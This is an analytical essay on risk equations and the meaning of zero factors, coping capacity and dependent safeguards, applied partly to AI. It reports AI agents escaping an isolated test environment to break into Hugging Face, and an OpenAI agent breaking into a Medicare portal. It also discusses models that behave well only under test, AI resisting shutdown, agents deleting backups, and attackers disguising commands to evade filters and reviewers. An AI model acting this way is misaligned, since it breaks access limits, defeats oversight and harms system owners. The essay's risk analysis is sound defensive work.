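An analyst who rounded exposure down to zero would report no risk, although the expected loss is 500 units. The isolation is still worth having, because the expected loss would be 10,000 units if exposure were certain to be 0.2. But to reduce the expected loss from 500 units to 1, the engineers would have to be 99.99% confident that the isolation works.

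The figure of 500 units also assumes that the hazard is no more likely when the isolation fails. If an intruder who defeated the isolation also raised the hazard's probability to 0.5 in those cases, the expected loss would be 2,500 units, even if the probability still averaged 0.1 overall.

The same problem affects any argument that a disaster is impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

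P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Even if an argument concludes that a disaster is impossible, some risk may remain because the argument could be flawed. For example, a report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's estimate.

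Both of those inputs are guesses, though Ord and colleagues offer some evidence that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A flaw could mean that the true probability is lower than an estimate of 30%, but when the estimate is zero, the true probability can only be the same or higher.

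A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by a different method reduces the doubt. It helps less if both arguments depend on the same mistaken assumption.

### When the factor might really be zero

Some factors really can be zero. A simple program, for instance, may contain no dangerous faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this possibility to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software, whose failures should be too rare to measure in advance. Fault-free software never fails, so:

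P(failure) = P(faulty) × P(failure | faulty)

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a program is fault-free, and a faulty one would fail once in 1,000 uses. The chance of failure on a single use is 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. A second program is known to have faults and fails once in 20,000 uses. For a single use the two are equally risky, but over many uses they are very different. If p is the chance that a program is fault-free and f is the failure rate of a faulty one, the chance of getting through n uses without a failure is:

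p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)ⁿ

Over 100,000 uses, the first program has about a 5% chance of failing at least once, and the second has more than a 99% chance. If each failure costs a little money and the program keeps running, the expected losses are the same. If the first failure would be a catastrophe, the first program is far safer because it might be perfect.

Testing can raise confidence that the program is fault-free, but how quickly depends on how often a faulty program would fail. If the first program passes 1,000 tests, the assessor's confidence should rise from 95% to about 98%. If a faulty program would fail only once in a million uses, the same tests would leave confidence almost unchanged. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in the standard Java libraries whose fault went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

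Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators deal with this in stages. Flight tests might provide only about 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million. But a regulator initially needs enough confidence only for the first six months with a small fleet. If those months are safe, they give the regulator evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues present this as a theory of how certification works and propose experiments to test it, including asking certifiers whether they find it plausible.

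### Other routes and lapses

A volcano with nobody living nearby can still ground aircraft or ruin crops far downwind, and a count of nearby residents would miss both. When harm can arrive by several routes, exposure is zero only if it is zero on every route. Closing the route that carries 90% of the risk leaves the other 10%, or more if an attacker switches to an open route.

A planner can close only the routes of exposure they have identified, and they may have missed some. Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents got out of what OpenAI had described as "a highly isolated environment" and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

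A factor can also be zero when it is inspected and rise later. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody connects an isolated computer to a network, the chance that it stays isolated for 35 years is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

Hendrycks and Mazeika consider zero risk impossible for real systems because of adversaries, rare extreme events, unexpected behaviour that emerges in complex systems, and dangers that nobody has thought of. They recommend adding "nines of reliability" instead. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, and zero risk would take infinitely many.

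Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that for existential risks, each extra nine is not worth much less than the one before. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, the average time until it happens is 100 years, and each extra nine multiplies that time by ten. This is correct if the improvement lasts. But over a single century, the first extra nine cuts the chance of catastrophe from about 63% to 10%, and the next cuts it from 10% to 1%. The second improvement is much smaller in absolute terms, so its value depends heavily on how long people can maintain it.

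### The security advisers who rejected zero

Security advisers at the US Department of Homeland Security helped protect events such as presidential inaugurations and the Super Bowl. In April 2010, they objected to the zeros produced by their formula, which multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. Often nobody had credible information about a plot. If the advisers entered zero for threat, the formula gave zero risk, even though the venue might be easy to attack and an attack might be devastating. A fence or an extra guard then appeared worthless.

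Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, designed an alternative called the Gravitational Risk Procedure, which it describes in the report *GRiP*. Threat, vulnerability and consequence are each scored from 0 to 100 and form the three dimensions of a cube. Each of the eight corners is a combination of lowest and highest scores, and an analyst decides how much risk each combination carries. The risk at any other point is a weighted average of the corner values, in which nearer corners count for more:

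Risk = Σ (Rᵢ / dᵢ²) / Σ (1 / dᵢ²)

Here Rᵢ is the risk value at corner i and dᵢ is the distance from the point to that corner. The name comes from the inverse-square law of gravity.

A small group of advisers suggested illustrative values for the corners. For a site with the highest vulnerability and consequence but no threat, they chose 92 out of 100. Argonne also used their judgements to build a weighted sum, 0.586 × consequence + 0.27 × vulnerability + 0.144 × threat. The table compares both methods with the product, rescaled so that its maximum is also 100:

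| Site | Consequence, vulnerability, threat | Product | Weighted sum | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable and easy to attack, no threat | 100, 100, 0 | 0 | 86 | 92 |
| The same site, moderate threat | 100, 100, 50 | 50 | 93 | 79 |
| The same site, highest threat | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing to lose, easy to attack, highest threat | 0, 100, 100 | 0 | 41 | 46 |

The weighted sum and the cube both give the first site a high score, as the advisers wanted. But they also give more than 40 points to a site where an attack would do no harm, while the product correctly gives it zero. Scoring that site above zero is like assigning flood risk to a plain with no people or property on it.

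In a sum, the effect of changing one term also doesn't depend on the others. A fence that lowers vulnerability by 50 points lowers the weighted sum by 13.5 points, whether or not anyone wants to attack the site. Adding is the right way to combine losses from separate hazards, but threat and vulnerability are two steps towards the same loss.

The cube can also give a lower risk when the threat increases. When the threat to the valuable site rises from 0 to 50, its risk falls from 92 to 79, because the site moves away from its corner and the average gives more weight to six other corners with lower values. Argonne compared the formulas mainly along the diagonal of the cube, where all three scores are equal and this problem does not appear.

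A risk formula can match the product whenever every factor is at its lowest or highest score and still differ from it at scores in between. Such a formula gives zero risk to a site with no threat and top scores for the other two factors, but it can give a risk of about 6 to a site with no threat and scores of 50 for the other two.

*GRiP* also offers a better answer to the advisers' complaint. It suggests that the zero they entered for threat was a best estimate, and that they thought the true threat might be slightly higher. They may also have suspected that such an attractive target would draw some threat. One remedy in the report is to replace the single number with a range, which can still be multiplied by the other factors. If a successful attack would cost $2 billion, half of attacks would succeed, and the yearly chance of an attack is between zero and 1 in 10,000, the expected loss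 is between zero and $100,000 a year. A fence that halves the chance of success is then worth up to $50,000 a year. This gives the advisers a reason to consider the fence without claiming that a site with no known threat is nearly as risky as one under the greatest threat.

The National Academies committee found that FEMA gave threat 20% of the weight and consequence 80% in most of its risk-based grant programmes. Population dominated the consequence term, so the formula came close to using population as a stand-in for risk, much as the government had done before 2004. The committee recommended that FEMA acknowledge this openly.

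### What zero would mean for an AI system

Hendrycks applies the warning about zero to AI alignment. A perfectly aligned system would have no chance of making a catastrophic decision, so the hazard would be zero. Hendrycks thinks perfect alignment is probably impossible. He would rather researchers talked about "making AI safer" than about "solving the alignment problem", because the search for a perfect solution could distract them from practical measures.

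An inspector could check some kinds of zero more easily than others:

| Factor | What would make it zero | What an inspector could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The system is unable to cause the harm, or never would | Whether the system exists, and how it behaves in tests | Abilities and tendencies that the tests did not reveal |
| Exposure | Nothing the system does reaches people, property or other systems | Whether it is switched off, and the connections it is known to have | Unknown connections, and the influence of its output on people who read it |
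| Vulnerability | Whatever the system does, those it reaches suffer no harm | Whether particular assets are protected, for example by encryption | Whether the protection will last, and what else the system could damage |

One success in a test proves that a system has a dangerous ability, but failures do not prove that it lacks the ability. If a system behaves well in 300 independent tests that resemble its real use, an inspector can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of misbehaviour above about 1%. If the system then makes a million decisions, it could still misbehave in thousands of them.

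The tests may not be independent either. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assuming independence can make software assessments extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a related 2022 paper, considers a nuclear safety system simple enough to be fault-free. A long run of successes could mean that the system has no faults, or that the tests were so closely correlated that passing one guaranteed passing the rest. An AI model that recognises tests and behaves well during them would produce the same run of successes as a safe model.

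Even a mathematical proof supports only part of an argument that a factor is zero. Ord and colleagues treat an argument's soundness as depending on whether its background theory is adequate, its model of the particular case is adequate, and its calculations are correct. If each condition has a 99% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the argument is about 97% likely to be sound. A computer-checked proof could make the calculations practically certain, but this would raise the likelihood only to about 98%. The proof would not show that the model included every way an AI system could affect the world.

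Zero vulnerability can also mean different things, depending on whether the term refers to the AI system or the people at risk. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023) defines vulnerability by the characteristics that make the AI system susceptible, and Hendrycks does the same for robustness research. If nobody could hack or trick a system, the risk from those attacks would be zero, but people would still be vulnerable to harm if the system pursued a bad goal of its own.

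It is easiest to verify that a factor is zero when people have given up the activity that creates the risk. Ord and colleagues discuss fears that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, and note that people could avoid any such risk by not turning the machines on. Likewise, an inspector can more easily confirm that a computer is off than that an AI system running on it is safe. But shutting the system down also gives up whatever good it would have done, and the risk may move elsewhere if another developer builds a similar one.

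## Coping, recovery and other things the equation leaves out

Planners can rarely reduce hazard, exposure or vulnerability to zero, so some hazards will do harm. The total loss then depends on coping capacity, the ability to limit harm once it has begun and to recover from it. Two towns with the same values for all three factors can suffer very different losses if one recovers faster.

### What slow recovery costs

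Suppose the same flood hits two towns with identical waterworks, and each loses 40% of its water supply. Engineers in the first town restore the supply steadily over 10 days, and those in the second take 100. On a graph of missing supply against time, each repair forms a triangle, and the area of the triangle is the total loss:

Total loss = ½ × initial loss × repair time

The first town loses ½ × 0.4 × 10 = 2 days of full supply, and the second loses 20. A risk equation that measures vulnerability by the damage on the first day gives both towns the same risk.

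Each day of delay before repairs begin loses 40% of a day's supply, twice the 20% lost for each extra day of steady repair. If the first town took 10 days to find the broken pipe and another 10 to fix it, it would lose 4 + 2 = 6 days of supply.

The exact product for expected loss can include all of this, because its last factor is the average loss once the hazard has reached people, and an analyst can count that loss for as long as it lasts. The product leaves out recovery only when the analyst uses a number for the initial damage alone, such as the share of a building's value that a storm destroys.

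When software fails, the time it takes someone to stop it can matter most. Knight Capital's faulty trading program lost $440 million in 45 minutes. If the losses came at a steady rate, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million, even though the fault and the accounts at risk would have been the same.

### Three places to put coping

Risk analysts have added coping to the equation in at least three ways. One comes from INFORM, an index that the European Commission runs with UN and humanitarian partners to compare countries' risk of humanitarian crises.

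| Where coping goes | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inside vulnerability | Hazard × vulnerability | Wisner and colleagues |
| In a divisor | Hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope | Hendrycks and Mazeika; Hendrycks |
| In a factor for lack of coping | Cube root of (hazard and exposure) × vulnerability × (lack of coping capacity) | INFORM |

Including coping in vulnerability avoids counting it twice, but hides whether a town needs stronger houses or faster ambulances. Separating the two is difficult. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose separate measures of vulnerability and coping for risks from advanced AI, but acknowledge that the two may overlap. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did not respond in any meaningful way. Multiplication requires such a definition, because coping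 could then reduce the harm by some fraction. They decided this definition would be too difficult to use, since nobody observes a disaster without a response.

The INFORM risk index separates coping capacity from vulnerability. *INFORM Risk Methodology*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides the UN's broad idea of vulnerability into three parts. It groups physical vulnerability, such as weak buildings, with hazard and exposure, keeps poverty and other social weaknesses under vulnerability, and puts weak institutions and infrastructure in a third dimension called "lack of coping capacity". Each dimension has a score from 0 to 10. The index multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root to return to that scale, so a country with scores of 8, 2 and 4 gets ³√64 = 4.

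The cube root shrinks the differences between countries without changing their order. If a country halves its lack of coping capacity, its score falls by about 21%, whereas the product itself falls by 50%. To halve its score by better coping alone, the country would have to cut its lack of coping capacity to an eighth of its original value.

The Joint Research Centre also applies the zero rule to coping, so risk is zero if a country's ability to cope and recover is "ideal". This seems too strong. INFORM counts early warning as part of coping, which can get people out of the way of a cyclone, but an earthquake gives almost no warning and no hospital can revive those it kills at once. A more accurate formula would separate the harm that people can undo from the harm they can't:

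Total loss = initial harm × (irreversible share + reversible share × lack of coping)

If a fifth of the harm is irreversible, perfect coping still leaves that fifth.

In parts of INFORM, a zero on one indicator does not make the combined score zero. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024) explain in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* that when INFORM multiplies indicators, it first reverses the scores so that low numbers mean more risk, and then reverses the result. In a simplified version, a country that scores 0 for earthquakes and 8 for floods would get 10 − √(10 × 2), or about 5.5. Multiplying the original scores would give zero, which would wrongly imply that having no earthquakes protects the country from floods.

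The audit found that INFORM's scores and risk categories change little under certain other formulas and weights. One possible reason is that countries with weak institutions also tend to be poor, so several formulas would rank them similarly. The result supports the stability of the ranking more than its accuracy. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek call statistical soundness necessary but not sufficient for a sound index.

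### Dividing by the ability to cope

Hendrycks introduces the divisor by returning to the example of the slippery floor. Someone who falls may recover sooner with better medical technology, so a greater ability to cope should lower the estimated risk. Dividing by the ability to cope has this effect, but neither Hendrycks nor the 2022 paper specifies a scale for measuring it, and the obvious scale doesn't work.

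Suppose coping is scored from 0 to 1, where 0.1 means that people can prevent or undo a tenth of the harm. If the expected loss without coping is half of everything at stake, dividing it by 0.1 gives a loss of five times the total at stake. Multiplying it by 0.9, the share of the harm that remains, gives a loss of 0.45 of the total.

| Share of harm people can prevent or undo | Half of everything, divided by coping | Half of everything, times lack of coping |
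|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.5 |

In the top row, people can undo all the harm, yet the risk after division is still a half. On this scale, dividing can raise the estimate but never lower it.

Division does work if coping means the speed of repair. In the example of the two towns, the repair time is the initial loss divided by the share of the supply that engineers restore each day. Substituting this into the formula for the triangle gives:

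Total loss = (initial loss)² / (2 × repair speed)

The first town restores 4% of its supply a day and loses the equivalent of 0.4² / (2 × 0.04) = 2 days of full supply. The second restores 0.4% a day and loses 20 days' worth. Because coping is now measured as a daily rate, the result is an amount of lost supply. The formula squares the initial loss because larger damage takes longer to repair at a given speed. A flood that knocks out twice as much supply therefore causes four times the total loss.

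### Whether permanent losses are infinitely bad

When the equation divides by the ability to cope, the risk gets larger and larger as that ability approaches zero. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this result. They argue that the risk is "limitlessly great" because people may be unable to cope if they lose control of a powerful AI system, and because existential catastrophes are permanent by definition. In the textbook, Hendrycks calls the risk "astronomically large or infinite" and describes such cases as a risk of ruin, meaning permanent destruction of the whole system.

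Permanence is a good reason to give risks such as human extinction far more weight than their immediate damage suggests. Society can learn from an ordinary disaster and prepare for the next, as many towns do after floods, but extinction would leave nobody to learn. A permanent loss also includes everything that would otherwise have followed.

A loss that is never recovered can still be finite. If engineers never repaired the waterworks, the missing 40% would add up to 20 years of full supply over 50 years. The total would be infinite only if the town would otherwise have needed water forever. Similarly, if there were a 1% chance each year that something else would end civilisation, its average remaining future would be 100 years, so extinction today would remove 100 years on average. With a smaller yearly chance, the loss might be millions of years, which is enormous but still finite.

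An infinite answer also prevents planners from comparing risks. The following table uses invented units of loss:

| Permanent loss | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Divided by zero coping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only copy of a manuscript burns | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | Infinite |
| Human extinction, with few safeguards | 1% | 1 trillion | 10 billion | Infinite |
| Human extinction, with better safeguards | 0.01% | 1 trillion | 100 million | Infinite |

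In the last column, the manuscript is as great a risk as extinction, and the safeguards that make extinction 100 times less likely do not reduce the risk. This conflicts with the advice in both works to keep reducing the chance of existential catastrophe. That advice makes sense if the loss is finite, however large, but not if every positive chance of it counts as the same infinite risk.

Dividing by coping capacity means that a zero factor no longer always makes the risk zero. If a disaster were impossible but nobody could cope with it, the equation would give 0 / 0, which is undefined, even though the expected loss is zero.

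Both works present the equation as a rough guide, so these problems are objections to calculating with the divisor more than to the concern behind it. An analyst can express that concern without the divisor by including the lost future in severity.

### When the hazard destroys the ability to cope

A town's ability to cope on an ordinary day may be a poor guide to its ability after a disaster. Suppose an earthquake seriously injures 100 people, of whom 90 survive if the hospital is working but only 40 if the earthquake has wrecked it. An analyst who looks at the hospital's usual record would predict 10 deaths, but if half of all strong earthquakes wreck the hospital, the average number of deaths is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 35.

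The coping factor therefore has to be estimated on the condition that the hazard has struck. INFORM's method makes this difficult because its measures of social vulnerability and coping are, in the Joint Research Centre's words, "hazard independent". They describe what a country has available in general, but a storm that cuts the roads may put much of it out of reach.

Computer systems have the same problem when a failure can reach the backups. Suppose a firm can normally restore 95% of the files that a faulty AI agent deletes. If the agent also deletes the backups in a fifth of such failures, the average share of files lost for good rises from 5% to 24%:

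(0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.24

Two of the design principles that Hendrycks and Mazeika take from safety engineering would help here. One is to give an agent only the permissions it needs, which would usually exclude access to the backups. The other is loose coupling, which means connecting parts of a system so that a rapid chain of failures is less likely and operators have more time to adjust.

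An AI system that resisted being switched off would be both more hazardous than other systems and harder to stop, so multiplying averages would understate the risk.

### The 2026 Medicare breach

Coping with an AI failure usually begins with someone noticing it. They can then shut the system down, reverse what they can and warn others. In 2026, a breach of an Australian government website showed how long it can take to notice a failure and to warn others.

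Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events, partly from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

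| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and records the breach | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI notifies Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | To 10 September | At least 29 |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness in the portal | To 15 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It then emailed Services Australia's address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear for nine days. But even if the agency had confirmed the problem within minutes of the email, the whole process would have taken 83 days instead of 88.

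Shutting the agent down in August would not have helped, because it had finished with the portal in June. Reversing its actions could have helped only partly. Staff can delete the small test file it created on the server, but they can't change the fact that OpenAI's systems have read the data.

The delay seems to have done little direct harm. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted any data or kept its access. But the weakness presumably remained open to anyone else who found it, and an attacker with worse intentions could have done more harm in those 88 days. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for how it handled its response.

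EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that in November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, but that on breach reporting these only ask officials to consider time limits and set no rule or starting date. The headline of a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), makes compulsory reporting sound more settled.

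A deadline would have shortened only one of the stages. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of recording the breach, the process would still have taken about 62 days, because most of that time passed before the company knew about it. A deadline that starts at discovery might also make some companies less willing to look for old incidents. Better logging and faster review of what agents do would have saved more time in this case.

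### Adapting society to AI

Companies and governments can also prepare for AI failures that they don't cause or control. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this adaptation. They define it as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. They distinguish three kinds of measure by where each comes in the chain of events, and illustrate them with spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a targeted email to trick an employee into giving away access:

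| Measure | What it does | Spear phishing example | Closest term in the risk equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes harmful use harder or more costly | Make staff contact details harder to find | Hazard (its probability) |
| Defence | Makes harmful use less likely to succeed | Train staff to recognise the emails | Vulnerability |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after it succeeds | Keep misleading documents on the server, so that stolen files are less useful | Coping capacity |

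Only the last row covers coping in the strict sense. For attacks on power or water systems, the remedies include spare capacity, rapid repair plans and compensation. For election manipulation, they include open investigations and, in extreme cases, rerunning the election.

Their main argument for adaptation is that controls on AI systems themselves will become less effective as the systems get cheaper to build. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from other downloadable models. A government that tried to control every system above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to supervise individual citizens.

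The argument is strongest for harms that society can survive and repair. If an AI system caused a permanent catastrophe, there would be no remedy, so society could rely only on avoidance and defence. Bernardi and colleagues offer adaptation as a complement to controls on AI systems, and make no claims about how well their example measures would work.

Researchers still know little about how well societies can cope with and recover from harm caused by AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, plans for responding to cyberattacks and media literacy programmes, but describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

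One difficulty is measuring the capacity to cope. Gandhi and colleagues applied their framework to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks in Australia. Their suggested indicators for coping with cyberattacks include how quickly organisations install security updates and how many people in a country use GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a rough measure of its supply of cybersecurity professionals. They did not calculate an overall score, and they found it hard to judge whether Australia's capacity was adequate without a standard or other countries to compare it with.

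They identified some weak points, including how well government bodies followed good cybersecurity practice. The following year, an AI agent broke into the Medicare portal. One breach can't validate the framework, since the same advice would apply to most governments, but it suggests that a rough checklist can be useful without a formula to combine its items.

### Harm without an event

The textbook's risk equation adds up the risks from hazardous events, such as a fall or a flood, so it leaves out harm that occurs without a distinct event. For example, a city built on soft ground may sink by a centimetre a year without any single accident to report.

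If each small step does the same amount of harm, an analyst can treat the process as a steady loss and multiply its rate by its duration. This method fails when the steps make one another worse. If the total harm grows with the square of the number of steps, ten steps that each do one unit of harm alone will do 100 units together, but an analyst who assessed them separately would predict only 10.

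Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a possible AI harm of this sort, which they call enfeeblement. In this scenario, people hand more and more important functions to machines and lose know-how, until humanity depends completely on machines and can no longer govern itself. Bernardi and colleagues also use gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers as one of their examples, and note that some cases of lost control may have no "user".

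Enfeeblement would also reduce coping capacity. Suppose a power company's staff give an AI system a tenth of their remaining tasks each year and soon forget how to do them. During an AI outage, they could still do 90% of the work after one year but only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) after ten, even if the AI system had become more reliable every year.

An analyst who studied only the chance of an outage would see the risk falling. Incident reports wouldn't reveal the problem either, because nothing goes wrong until the outage. The company could detect it by measuring coping directly, for instance with regular drills where staff work without the system.

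Delegation is not always harmful, and people have given up many skills to machines and been better off. Hendrycks and Mazeika list enfeeblement among hazards they call speculative. Whether delegation is dangerous depends on which skills people lose, how quickly they could relearn them and whether they could still take decisions back from machines.

### Harm from the response

Measures against a hazard can also do harm. Simpson and colleagues' climate framework allows for this by including people's responses as a fourth element. In their Caribbean example, fishers responded to poor catches in a way that damaged the reefs protecting the coast.

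Such harm does not fit into the product as another factor, because some of it happens whether or not the hazard does. It has to be added:

Expected loss = P(hazard) × loss given the response + harm from the response

Evacuation has helped keep cyclone deaths low in Cuba, but moving thousands of people can cause road accidents and interrupt medical care. Suppose an evacuation causes two deaths on average, and a flood would kill 200 people if they stayed at home. If everyone leaves in time, the evacuation saves lives on average only when the chance of a flood is above 1%. Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability leaves out the deaths caused by the evacuation, so it would look worthwhile however unlikely the flood was.

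Restrictions on AI have drawbacks of this kind too. Removing knowledge of viruses from an AI model, or blocking questions about them, might hinder a bioterrorist but could also hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease, as Bernardi and colleagues point out. They argue that better adaptation would let society keep more of the benefits of such knowledge at an acceptable risk.

Shutting down a system can also be expensive, and the cost rises as people come to depend on it. If switching it off costs $1 million and leaving a faulty system running costs $50 million, an operator who wants to minimise the expected loss should switch it off whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 2%. If growing dependence raises the cost of a shutdown to $10 million, the threshold rises to 20%. The operator would then have good reason to ignore warnings that would once have justified a shutdown, even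 though the switch still works.

### Who bears the loss

A single total does not show who suffers the loss, and the choice of unit can change which places appear most at risk. The Joint Research Centre notes that disasters kill, injure and displace people mostly in developing countries, while their economic costs fall mostly on industrialised ones. A planner who measures risk in dollars will therefore tend to protect richer places than one who measures it in deaths.

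The same financial loss can also harm a poor household more than a rich one. Suppose two households each lose $5,000 in a flood, one with a yearly income of $10,000 and the other with $100,000. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, the poorer household loses ln(10,000 / 5,000) ≈ 0.69 units of welfare and the richer one loses ln(100,000 / 95,000) ≈ 0.05. The loss is then more than 13 times as bad for the poorer household. An analyst could account for this by weighting losses before adding them up, but would have to defend the weights, since they depend on a moral judgement as well as on data.

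Compensation can change who bears a loss without changing the initial damage. Bernardi and colleagues point out that if people who lost their jobs to AI received more than their old wages, they would be better off financially. A factor between 0 and 1 can't represent that, because it can reduce a loss to zero but can't turn it into a gain. Somebody has to pay the compensation, so a gain to the workers is not necessarily a gain to society.

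How losses are divided affects how much people spend on preventing them. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI ran the agent, while an Australian agency had to investigate and repair its portal. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $1 million and reduce expected harm by $5 million. If the developer bears only 10% of the harm, the safeguard saves it $500,000, so the developer has no financial reason to buy the safeguard unless its share rises above 20%. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". These could raise the developer's share, though fines paid to a government don't by themselves compensate the people harmed.

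## Risk models that represent dependence

Multiplying averages ignores correlation and feedback, but analysts have other models that can include them. Four common ones are:

| Model | What the analyst puts in | What the model does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree | A starting event, and the chance of each later step given the steps before it | Multiplies the chances along each path | The probability of every outcome |
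| Common-cause model | How often each safeguard fails, and what share of failures have a shared cause | Adds shared failures to coincidental ones | The chance that all the safeguards fail together |
| Bayesian network | Which variables affect which, and how strongly | Recalculates the other probabilities when one variable becomes known | The probability of any variable, given the evidence |
| Two-level model | The options and aims of a defender and an attacker | Finds the attacker's best reply to each defence | The defence that does best against those replies |

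Suppose a company lets an AI agent run commands on its computers, and attackers sometimes trick it into issuing harmful ones. An automatic filter misses 10% of harmful commands, and a human reviewer checks whatever gets past it. In separate tests on a similar mix of commands, the reviewer also missed 10% of the harmful ones. If the filter's and the reviewer's mistakes were independent, 1% of harmful commands would get past both.

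### Event trees

An event tree begins with one event, such as a harmful command, and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Each branch has a conditional probability. Suppose the commands that get past a filter are also the hardest for a human reviewer to recognise, so the reviewer misses 30% of them, and that backups fail 20% of the time.

| Path | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
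| Filter stops the command | 0.9 | None |
| Filter misses it, reviewer stops it | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | None |
| Both miss it, backups work | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.024 | $10,000 |
| Both miss it, backups fail | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006 | $1 million |

The expected loss is $6,240 for each harmful command. Using the reviewer's overall rate of 10% instead of 30% would have given $2,080. The tree also shows a 0.6% chance of losing $1 million, which matters a great deal if the company could not survive that loss.

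A fault tree works backward from a disaster to its possible causes. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that engineers use fault trees to find the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the disaster. In this example, all three protections have to fail, unless one stolen password lets an attacker bypass them all.

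### Failures with a common cause

The company can't know that the reviewer misses 30% of what gets past the filter unless somebody has tested the two together. A common-cause model uses a rougher estimate, the share of each safeguard's failures that come from something affecting both, such as commands written in an obscure programming language. If that share is a fifth, each safeguard's 10% failure rate consists of 2% shared failures and 8% separate ones:

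P(both miss) = 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264

The two safeguards therefore miss 2.64% of harmful commands together. Most of that comes from the shared failures, so reducing those helps most:

| Change | Chance that every safeguard misses |
|---|---|
| None | 2.64% |
| Halve the separate failures | 0.02 + 0.04² = 2.16% |
| Halve the shared failures | 0.01 + 0.08² = 1.64% |
| Add a third safeguard with the same shared failures | 0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 2.05% |

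With fully independent safeguards, the third would have cut the chance from 1% to 0.1%.

For quantities such as financial losses, statisticians have a more flexible tool called a copula. It combines the probability distribution of each quantity with a description of how the quantities tend to move together, without requiring anyone to know why they do. Touzet and colleagues suggest using copulas for failures that spread across many AI agents, but warn that choosing the right one is difficult.

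### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can include the cause of a dependence as one of its variables. The network is a diagram in which arrows join the variables. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables whose arrows point to it.

Suppose attackers disguise 10% of their harmful commands. Each safeguard misses 55% of the disguised commands and 5% of the plain ones, which still averages 10%. The network has an arrow from "disguised" to each safeguard. It has no arrow between the safeguards, which means that their mistakes are independent once we know whether the command was disguised. The chance that both miss is:

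(0.1 × 0.55²) + (0.9 × 0.05²) = 0.0325

An analyst can also use the network to update estimates. If the filter has missed a harmful command, the chance that the command was disguised rises from 10% to 55%, and the chance that the reviewer will miss it too rises from 10% to 32.5%. The network can also show the effect of a change in tactics. If attackers disguised half of their harmful commands, each safeguard would miss 30% of them and both would miss about 15%, whereas multiplying the two 30% rates would give only 9%.

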